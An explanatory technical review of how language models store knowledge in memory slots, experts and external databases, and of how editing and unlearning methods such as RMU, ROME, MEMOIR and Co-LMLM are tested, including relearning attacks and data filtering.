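# Storing Knowledge in Memory Slots or Experts so that It Can Be Edited or Removed

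## How models store knowledge, and how its removal is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training doesn't assign each piece of knowledge to its own set of parameters. For each batch of text, an algorithm measures the prediction error, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error (the gradient), and adjusts all the parameters together. A sentence about the French Revolution and a line of Python code change many of the same parameters, so by the end of training each parameter holds a little information about many different things.

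Localisation means confining a piece of knowledge or a capability to a known, limited set of parameters so that an engineer can find it. The set might be one row in a table, one sub-network among hundreds, or a block that the developers reserve before training.

Such an address would help with continual learning, editing and unlearning. Continual learning adds knowledge to a finished model without damaging what it already does. It needs somewhere safe to write, but related knowledge can also be stored elsewhere. Editing changes a single fact, such as who leads a country, so the engineer has to find the parameters from which the model actually reads that fact. Unlearning deletes knowledge, usually because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. It is the most demanding of the three because the address must hold all of the model's knowledge of the subject, since any copy in other parameters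 would remain after the deletion.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it in a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained further on 60,000 medical exam questions. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, raised the model's accuracy on such questions from 34.4% to 39.8%. But its accuracy on general trivia fell from 25.6% to 16.3%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by 44%.

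LoRA, a popular technique that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. It did less harm in the same experiment (trivia accuracy fell to 19.3%) but showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that both techniques change weights that the model uses for every input.

The damage can be far worse when the new material is narrow. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. Developers can reduce this loss by mixing old training data in with the new, but the amount of old data they need grows as the model learns more.

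### From the feed-forward layer to the memory layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks with two main parts each. An attention layer moves information between the tokens of a text. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. In its simplest form it computes

FFN(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

where x is the vector of numbers that represents the token, W₁ is a matrix that turns it into a longer vector, σ is a simple non-linear function, and W₂ is a matrix that brings the result back to the original length. One can read this as a kind of lookup. The layer compares the token with each row of W₁, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding column of W₂ goes into the output. But it is a lookup in which every row takes part for every token. In the model that Lin and colleagues used, one such layer has about 50 million parameters, and each token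 passes through all of them.

A memory layer makes the lookup sparse. It holds a large trainable table of slots, each with a key that the layer matches and a value that it reads out. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, set out the version on which later work builds. For each token it goes through four steps:

1. A small learned network turns the token's vector x into a query, q.
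2. The layer scores each key kᵢ by its inner product with the query, q · kᵢ, and keeps only the k highest-scoring slots. Call this set I.
3. A softmax turns the surviving scores into positive weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ), where j runs over I.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the values in those slots: m(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, with i again running over I.

If k is 2 and the two best scores are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is about 73% of the first stored vector plus 27% of the second. The other slots contribute nothing to the output, so they receive no gradient, and a training example changes only the values that the model reads while processing it.

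With a million slots, the second step would need a million comparisons for each token. Lample and colleagues avoid this with product keys. They split each key into two halves and store two lists of half-keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each list, is the key of one slot, so two lists of 1,024 entries give 1,048,576 keys. The layer also splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list, which takes 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors. It keeps the best k entries from each list, forms the k² pairs, adds the two scores in each pair and takes the best k pairs. For k = 32, that means scoring 1,024 candidate pairs.

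The shortcut finds the same top k pairs as a full search. If a half-key is outside the top k of its list, at least k other half-keys in that list score higher, and joining each of them to the same partner gives a better pair. No pair containing the lower-scoring half-key can therefore be in the top k. For editing, this design means that changing a value affects only one slot, whereas changing a half-key shifts the addresses of all 1,024 slots that share it.

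Lample and colleagues designed the layer for capacity and speed, not deletion. With one memory layer, a 12-layer model predicted news text slightly better than a 24-layer model without one (perplexity 15.6 against 16.0) and ran about twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) scaled the design to 128 billion memory parameters and found the largest gains on factual questions. With a base model of 373 million parameters, their improved memory model scored 28.1 on the TriviaQA benchmark, compared with 17.7 for the plain model and 19.9 for a mixture-of-experts model with somewhat more total parameters. Tables of this kind seem well suited to storing facts, but they cannot replace all the ordinary layers. Performance peaked at about three memory layers and declined when Berges and colleagues replaced more.

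Although each slot has an exact address, a given fact may not. In the model of Lin and colleagues, each of four lookup heads reads 32 slots, each a row of 1,024 numbers, for every token, so even a short sentence touches many slots. Some of those slots probably help with syntax or with the general subject. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch of new text had read, catastrophic forgetting returned. They limited the drop in NaturalQuestions performance to 11% only by training just the slots that the new text used much more than ordinary text did.

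### Experts and routers

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models split the feed-forward layer more coarsely. In place of one large network there are many smaller ones, the experts, and a small learned function, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write it as follows. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to give each expert a score, r(x) = Wᵣ · x, and the layer's output is

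y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the K experts with the highest scores

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the gate weights gᵢ(x) are the router's scores after normalisation.

The formula for an MoE layer is nearly the same as the one for a memory layer. The rows of the router matrix act as the keys. If each expert shrinks until it returns the same vector for every input, it becomes a value, and the MoE layer becomes a memory layer with one tiny expert per slot. Some designs fall between the two, such as PEER, which Berges and colleagues used as a comparison. Each PEER slot holds a pair of vectors that together form a very thin matrix, so it computes something simple from the token instead of returning a constant.

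In practice, experts are coarser units of storage than memory slots. Lin and colleagues put the typical number of experts at 10 to 100, while a token in a memory layer activates between 0.03% and 0.0002% of the table. An expert is big enough to hold a good part of a subject, along with much else. Ordinary training doesn't require the router to sort by topic, and Jin and colleagues assume that a finished MoE model has hazardous and general knowledge mixed across the same experts. Both architectures also have attention layers and embeddings (the vectors that represent the vocabulary) that all tokens share, and any knowledge stored there is outside the slots and experts.

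### Suppression and removal

When a model no longer answers a question, the knowledge may have been removed from its parameters or only suppressed. Suppressed knowledge is still stored in the model's remaining parameters, but the model does not express it.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly. The definition uses facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed such a fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those that the same training and unlearning would have produced if the other year had been correct and had appeared in the training texts. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which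 measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict the other.

Researchers cannot check this directly, so they use weaker standards. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set, the data whose knowledge is to be removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks the outcomes in levels. The lowest is behavioural suppression, which withstands ordinary prompts but little else, and the survey places most gradient-based methods there. At the next level, the knowledge is weaker inside the network but still partly recoverable.

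These differences are easy to miss because researchers use the term "machine unlearning" both for lowering the probability of certain outputs and for editing facts, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the term's overuse. To interpret a claim that a method "unlearns" a subject, readers therefore need to know how its inventors tested it.

### WMDP and RMU

Much of that testing relies on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Successful unlearning should lower the score towards that figure without changing results on general tests.

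The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which has since become the standard method for comparison. RMU works on hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer of the network to the next. It picks a layer fairly early in the model and a random direction u, and fine-tunes with two losses:

- forget loss: the average of ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² over text from the forget set
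- retain loss: the average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over text from the retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same

Here h_old and h_new are the hidden states at the chosen layer before and during unlearning, and c sets how far the method pushes them. The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. As a result, the later layers receive a large, meaningless vector for hazardous text, and much the same hidden states as before for ordinary text. An earlier version steered towards a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the vectors larger, and that a random direction worked just as well.

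On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but RMU did not cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from related harmless knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level, and on computer security from 65% to 45%. College biology lost only about five points.

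The evidence that RMU removes knowledge is mixed. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the hidden states, and these did little better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would make the model give the answer failed after 2,500 steps, where fewer than 50 had sufficed on the original model. But RMU changes weights in only three neighbouring layers, and when Li and colleagues used the first version of the method and then fine-tuned the model on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They had designed RMU for models that stay on the company's servers, and they said that it does not protect a model whose weights are public.

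### The relearning test

That last experiment is a relearning test, in which researchers fine-tune the model after removal and measure how quickly and fully the knowledge returns. The test has an obvious weakness because if an attacker trains the model on biology and it then answers biology questions, the training may have restored hidden knowledge or simply taught the model biology.

Deeb and Roger found a way to test whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge left in the weights or teaches it anew. They collected facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place, and unlearned all of them. Knowing when Pac-Man came out, for example, does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They then divided the facts at random into a set T, which the attacker may use, and a set V, which the attacker never sees. The attacker fine-tunes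 on T, and the test measures accuracy on V. If accuracy on V rises, the answers must still have been in the weights.

Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B. The attacker had 628 facts for training, with 157 others held back for the test, and could make up to six passes over the data at whichever of six learning rates worked best. Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two alternatives. One of these, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set badly while it trains normally on the retain set. The other trains on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%, and reported

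recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Harsher unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was made strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. This showed that the common unlearning methods of 2024 mostly hid the information instead of removing it.

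Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, then unlearned those facts. The recovery rate was unusually low in this test for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, at below 35%, but remained high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning leaves shallower traces, which are easier to erase. If so, removing freshly inserted, made-up facts is an easier test than removing the facts in real unlearning sets, which matters for interpreting many later experiments.

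The test can also miss information that is still in the network. Retraining on T works because whatever hides the facts in T tends to hide those in V too. Deeb and Roger say that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, the attack might fail. They built one model that hid some birth years but still reported others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The concern remains, though, and it applies to memory tables, where two unrelated facts may well be stored in different rows.

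Newer methods have narrowed the gap without any special architecture. In *RepSelect*, Sondej (2026) attributes the failures to editing representations that the forget set shares with the retain set, which a fine-tuning attacker can easily restore. His method filters these shared directions out of each update. After relearning, the reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with five established methods.

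### Data filtering as the reference

The natural standard of comparison for removal is a model that never saw the material. Data filtering produces one by leaving the unwanted documents out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed any document with two or more terms from a blocklist of biological-threat vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. In earlier work, attackers typically undid such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

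It is tempting to turn this into a single scale of tokens until the knowledge returns. The published figures do not allow it.

| Study | Model | Attacker's data | Yardstick | Filtered model | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biological-threat text | Knowledge after a fixed budget | Substantial resistance up to 300 million tokens | Not compared here |
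| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | Biology text | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology | 85 million (light filter), 92 million (strict) | 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, trained on educational web pages | Medical papers | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers | 0.10 million | 0.15 million, applied on top of filtering |
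| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Ordinary fine-tuning data | WMDP-Bio accuracy after 250 million tokens | Not compared here | Rises from 44.1% to 78.3% (before unlearning: 83.2%) |

An attacker needed about 90 million tokens of training to undo filtering in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), and about 100,000 in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). The two papers used different subjects, corpora and models. *DETER* also gave the attacker the learning rate and schedule that reached the target fastest. Its target, the performance of an unfiltered model, may also have been easy to reach, because that model had no special training on medical papers and a little training on their style probably closes much of the gap.

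An attacker can also recover removed knowledge using data unrelated to the forbidden subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes how harmless text with no overlap with the target can restore forgotten content, and the result of Jin and colleagues in the last row came from ordinary fine-tuning that any downstream user might do. Some researchers test only one small attack budget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) allows 50 documents and at most 500 steps. It acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and claims only that its ranking of methods holds at that budget.

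Slow relearning does not prove removal either. Deeb and Roger had warned that some methods simply make fine-tuning harder. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the medical documents out of pretraining and, every 50 steps, also trained the model to predict some of those documents badly. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the model that had only been filtered. Filtering alone had already kept the medical knowledge out, so part of that difference must reflect resistance to learning the subject. This resistance is useful to anyone releasing weights, but it makes the number of tokens an unreliable measure of what the weights contain unless a filtered model has gone through the same attack.

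Filtering also has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A developer who wants a full version for vetted researchers and a restricted one for the public has to pay for two pretraining runs. Filtering also requires labeling the data, which is error-prone. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser setting would let more hazardous text through, and the model would learn from it in parameters that nobody has marked. This problem motivates gradient masking, which keeps the flagged documents in pretraining but lets them update only parameters that the developers intend to delete.

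## Changing single facts: located layers, added memories and external stores

Gradient masking has to begin with pretraining, but a developer who wants to correct one fact usually has a finished model. The oldest approach is to find the layer that holds the fact and edit it there. Another is to leave the original weights unchanged and attach a small memory for corrections. A third is to keep facts in a database outside the network, so that a fact can be removed by deleting an entry, but a model must be pretrained with such a database to use it.

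### Finding the fact in an ordinary layer

The best-known way to edit a fact in an ordinary transformer is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the fact with a technique called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record all its hidden states.
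2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, so Meng and colleagues chose to edit those layers.

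ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. It takes the vector k* that enters the matrix when the model reads the subject, and searches for an output v* that would make the model give the new answer. It then replaces the matrix W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying by k* gives Ŵk* = v*, so the layer returns the new value for this subject. C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that are common in other text. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row. It can still alter every number in the matrix, so the edit locates the fact only to a whole layer, which is much coarser than a slot.

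Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own dataset of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. After editing GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's famous landmark. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of the change can reveal which layer someone edited, and how the edited matrix can reveal the type of fact.

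On average, edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether larger tracing effects also went with better edits for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, knew, and edited them with ROME at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

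A ceiling effect probably accounts for some of this. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

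Because each layer adds information to a running total, an edit at one layer seems able to override what other layers contribute. This would make an answer easier to correct, since an edit at any of many layers would work. Deleting the original fact would be harder, because the unedited layers may still contain it.

### Where the model looks facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) blame the tracing method instead of localisation itself. They argue that a model recalls a fact in two stages. Early and middle feed-forward layers look the fact up, for example by adding "basketball" to the vector that represents an athlete. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer in the right format. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the output, so they tend to pick those used for extraction. Editing these components can block one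 route to the answer but leave the fact available through other routes.

Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to read each athlete's sport from the hidden states, in order to find the lookup stage for a dataset of 1,567 athletes. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B). For CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for such probes, they measured which feed-forward layers supplied information to the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts, with one loss to teach the new answers and others to preserve the model's behavior on the remaining facts and general text.

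The first version of the paper gives exact figures for editing 16 athletes in Gemma-7B and 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B. Lower is better in every column except the fourth. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of tracing by effects on the output.

| Components trained | Athletes: old answer, original wording | Athletes: old answer, multiple choice | Accuracy on other athletes | CounterFact: old answer, multiple choice |
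|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.1% | 10.8% | 97.0% | 29.5% |
| Causal tracing | 58.6% | 94.5% | 99.4% | 48.1% |
| Attribution patching | 44.7% | 89.5% | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Random components | 88.3% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 65.1% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.1% | 16.6% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Whole model | 35.4% | 15.5% | 89.0% | 41.1% |

The CounterFact column is the cleaner comparison because every edit there completely removed the old answer in the original wording, so the edits differ only when the question changes form. With the athletes, the edits guided by tracing had partly failed even in the original wording. Training the whole model came close to fact lookup on multiple choice but did more damage elsewhere. Guo and colleagues measured its MMLU score at 57.3%, against 61.1% for fact lookup.

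They also ran the relearning test of Deeb and Roger, retraining on half of the edited athletes and testing on the other half. Averaged over three models, about 20% of the forgotten information came back after fact-lookup edits and as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. This is good evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output. The case for fact lookup over no localisation is weaker, since edits to the whole model or to random components were also competitive in this test. The samples were also small, with 8 of 16 or 32 of 64 edited athletes held out. On CounterFact, relearning was at most 7% for every method, so the test could not distinguish between them.

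### Whether the right location helps at all

A fair test of localisation needs a model in which the researchers know where the knowledge is. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built such a model for *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* using TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors. A model can learn about these authors only from the benchmark, so researchers can train a reference model that has never seen the ones to be forgotten. The forget set was 10% of the questions, and the retain set was the other 90%.

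Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on the retain set. They then trained each model on the forget set, updating only a random 10% of its value vectors, the columns of W₂ in the feed-forward formula. Finally, they unlearned the forget set in two ways, once by changing those same vectors and once by changing a different random 10%. If location matters, changing the same vectors should make the model forget more for the same loss of other knowledge.

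It did not. Lee and colleagues compared the two with four unlearning methods, two models and two scores, and the differences were small and went in both directions, with every p-value above 0.3. They then gave the optimiser the more direct target of matching the outputs of each feed-forward layer in the reference model, and the wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones. In a separate experiment, randomly chosen vectors gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than those chosen by any of the three existing localisation methods tested.

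These scores all measure the model's outputs, however, and changing the wrong parameters could produce the right outputs while the original traces remain. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem with *LACUNA*, a set of 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained to store personal data in known parameters. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and used gradient masking so that each group's data updated only its own random 5% of the eligible parameters. Three groups form the forget set and the other three form the retain set.

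This design lets Boglioni and colleagues measure directly how well unlearning targets the right parameters. They score each parameter by how much, or in what direction, unlearning changed it, then calculate the probability that a random parameter from the planted region scores higher than one from outside it. This probability is 1 for perfect targeting and 0.5 for indiscriminate change. When they unlearned e-mail addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest existing method they tested, reached 0.515. It suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" that was given the right parameters and reached 0.915.

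The difference showed up after further training, when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on planted data about other people. They then prompted the models 200 times to see which of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked. For e-mail addresses, the oracle leaked least, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods designed to locate knowledge first, leaked large parts of the forget set. But SimNPO leaked as little as the oracle for the numerical fields, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

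The oracle also used a different unlearning objective from its three rivals, so its advantage may not come from location alone. The two studies are still compatible. Many sets of parameters can change what a model says, as Lee and colleagues found, but if the wrong set is changed, fine-tuning may expose the knowledge that remains. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) support this reading in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They identified vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, whereas ablating them removed the associated knowledge and made the models harder to attack.

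In both experiments with known locations, the locations were known because researchers had put the knowledge there. A developer with an ordinary finished model doesn't know where its knowledge is stored, and the methods for finding it have a poor record. Editing a located layer therefore leaves the architecture unchanged, but the developer can never be sure that the layer held the only copy.

### Attaching a memory for corrections

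Adding new parameters for the edits avoids the search for where a fact is stored. The original weights stay frozen, and the hard part becomes deciding which inputs should use the new parameters. Researchers judge the result by three measures: reliability (the edited question gets the new answer), generalisation (paraphrases of it do too) and locality (unrelated questions get the same answers as before). *WISE* (2024) describes achieving all three at once as an "impossible triangle" for the methods of its time.

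*Aging with GRACE* (2022) uses distance to decide when to apply a stored edit. Its codebook is a list of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that the edited prompt produced at a chosen layer, and the value is a trained vector that replaces the layer's output. If a new input's hidden state falls within the radius of the nearest key, the model uses the stored value. Otherwise it runs as normal. An edit far from all existing keys creates a new entry. An edit near a key with the same answer enlarges that entry's radius, but if the answers differ, the method divides the space between the two keys.

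*WISE* copies one feed-forward matrix and trains the edits into the copy, which it calls a side memory. The model switches to the side memory when the two matrices' outputs for an input differ by more than a threshold. Training increases this difference for edited questions and reduces it for unrelated ones. To limit interference, *WISE* trains batches of edits in different random parts of the side memory and later merges them.

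Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) combine a trainable memory with a stored fingerprint of each edit in *MEMOIR*. They place an empty matrix W_m beside the original matrix W₀ in one layer, so that the output becomes

W₀a + W_m(M ⊙ a)

where a is the vector that enters the matrix and M is a mask of ones and zeros that selects some of the columns of W_m. In Llama-3-8B, the mask comes from the prompt as follows:

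1. Average the vectors a over the prompt's tokens, and subtract the typical average for unrelated prompts.
2. Mark the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 entries.
3. Shuffle the marks with a fixed permutation, so that edits do not all fall on the columns that matter most to the original model.

The edit trains only the selected columns, and the system saves the mask. When a new prompt arrives, the system computes its mask and finds the saved mask that overlaps with it most. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the model reads the memory through the saved mask; otherwise it ignores the memory. Paraphrases activate similar entries, so their masks overlap with the original more strongly than the masks of unrelated prompts do.

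Wang and colleagues compared these methods in Llama-3-8B, adding edits one after another from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. They also tested AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that restricts each change to directions that should not affect the knowledge to be kept. Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and locality, where 1.00 is the best possible score.

| Method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
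|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.02 | Not tested |
| AlphaEdit | 0.98 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.79 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.46 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.39 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.92 / 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |

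The two methods that edit the original weights eventually destroy the model's answers, ROME within 100 edits and AlphaEdit by 7,000. GRACE retains almost every edit but applies few of them to paraphrased prompts, and in Mistral-7B its generalisation fell to 0.02 after 1,000 edits. WISE generalises edits about as well as it retains them, but new edits overwrite old ones. MEMOIR declines more than GRACE as edits accumulate, but it has the best average of the three scores at every stage in the table. Its gate accounts for much of the advantage. When Wang and colleagues let every prompt read the memory through its own mask, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.68 and generalisation from 0.85 to 0.77.

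The perfect locality scores somewhat overstate how well these methods avoid damaging other knowledge. Meng and colleagues warned that ZsRE detects such damage poorly, because its unrelated questions are usually far from the edited subject, while errors tend to spread to similar subjects. A score of 1.00 therefore shows only that the gate ignores distant questions. Edits also carry over poorly to other kinds of text. On a set of more complex passages, 75 edits with MEMOIR raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.38, about the same as with WISE.

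MEMOIR's addresses also overlap. Each edit uses 4,096 of 14,336 columns, so after 1,000 edits the average column has been used in about 286 of them. Erasing one edit's columns would therefore damage many other edits. Deleting only the edit's saved mask would leave its changes in the matrix, and its prompt might then match another edit's mask.

The main weakness of attached memories for unlearning is that the frozen original model still holds the old fact, and anyone with the weights can detach the memory and recover that fact. Attached memories suppress old knowledge without removing it, so they are suited to correcting models whose owner controls them. Slots that are part of the model from pretraining can, at least in principle, hold the only copy of a fact.

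### Keeping facts in a database

Using an external database takes this idea further, with the aim of keeping facts out of the weights from the start. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, for *Co-LMLM* ("continuous-query limited memory language model").

Before pretraining, two small annotation models label the corpus. One marks the pieces of text that state facts, such as a date or a place name, and the other writes a question that each piece answers. During pretraining, the language model receives the facts as input but is not trained to predict them. It learns to predict the other text and to emit a special marker where a fact should come. A second loss trains the hidden state at that marker to resemble the vector for the matching question and to differ from the vectors for other questions.

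After training, Feldman and colleagues run the model over the corpus once more and save each marked fact as a database entry. The key is the model's hidden state at the marker, and the value is the text of the fact. Wikipedia alone produced about 240 million entries. When the model later writes a marker, the system finds the closest key and inserts its text, and the model continues from there. The lookup resembles a memory layer's, except that it returns a single text entry linked to its source document.

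The arrangement greatly helps small models. With the database, the 360-million-parameter model scored 31.4% on TriviaQA, while an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data scored 7.5%. The two models scored similarly on general language tasks.

To unlearn something, the developer deletes the relevant entries. Feldman and colleagues tested this on TOFU. Its main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. Deletion scored above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test found no significant difference between the two models. Deletion also did not reduce the model's general usefulness, whereas NPO, an unlearning method that changes the weights, did. This does not prove that the two models are the same, but it is the result one would expect if the forgotten facts were only in the database.

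Whether they were is a question about leakage. Feldman and colleagues approached it by preventing the model from emitting the marker, so that it had to answer from its weights. They did this on general factual benchmarks, not on TOFU:

| 360-million-parameter model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-LMLM with database | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM, retrieval disabled | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 |
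| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 |

The large drops show that the good scores came from the database. They are weaker evidence that the weights don't contain the facts, because on the first three benchmarks the ordinary model scored hardly higher than Co-LMLM did without retrieval. T-REx, where models complete factual statements, is more informative. Co-LMLM still scored 27.4% there without the database, but this was well below the ordinary model's score, so training did keep many facts out of the weights. Some of the 27.4% will be guesswork, and some probably reflects facts that the annotators failed to mark or that the model learned from surrounding text. The check could also miss facts that are in the weights, since a model trained to look facts up may do badly without the database. Fine-tuning it to answer without the marker, as in a relearning test, would be a more demanding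 check.

TOFU also makes deletion look easier than it would be in practice, because its invented authors appear nowhere else. A real fact may be in hundreds of entries with different wordings, and the developer has to find them all. The link from each entry to its source helps more with requests to remove a document than with requests to remove a subject.

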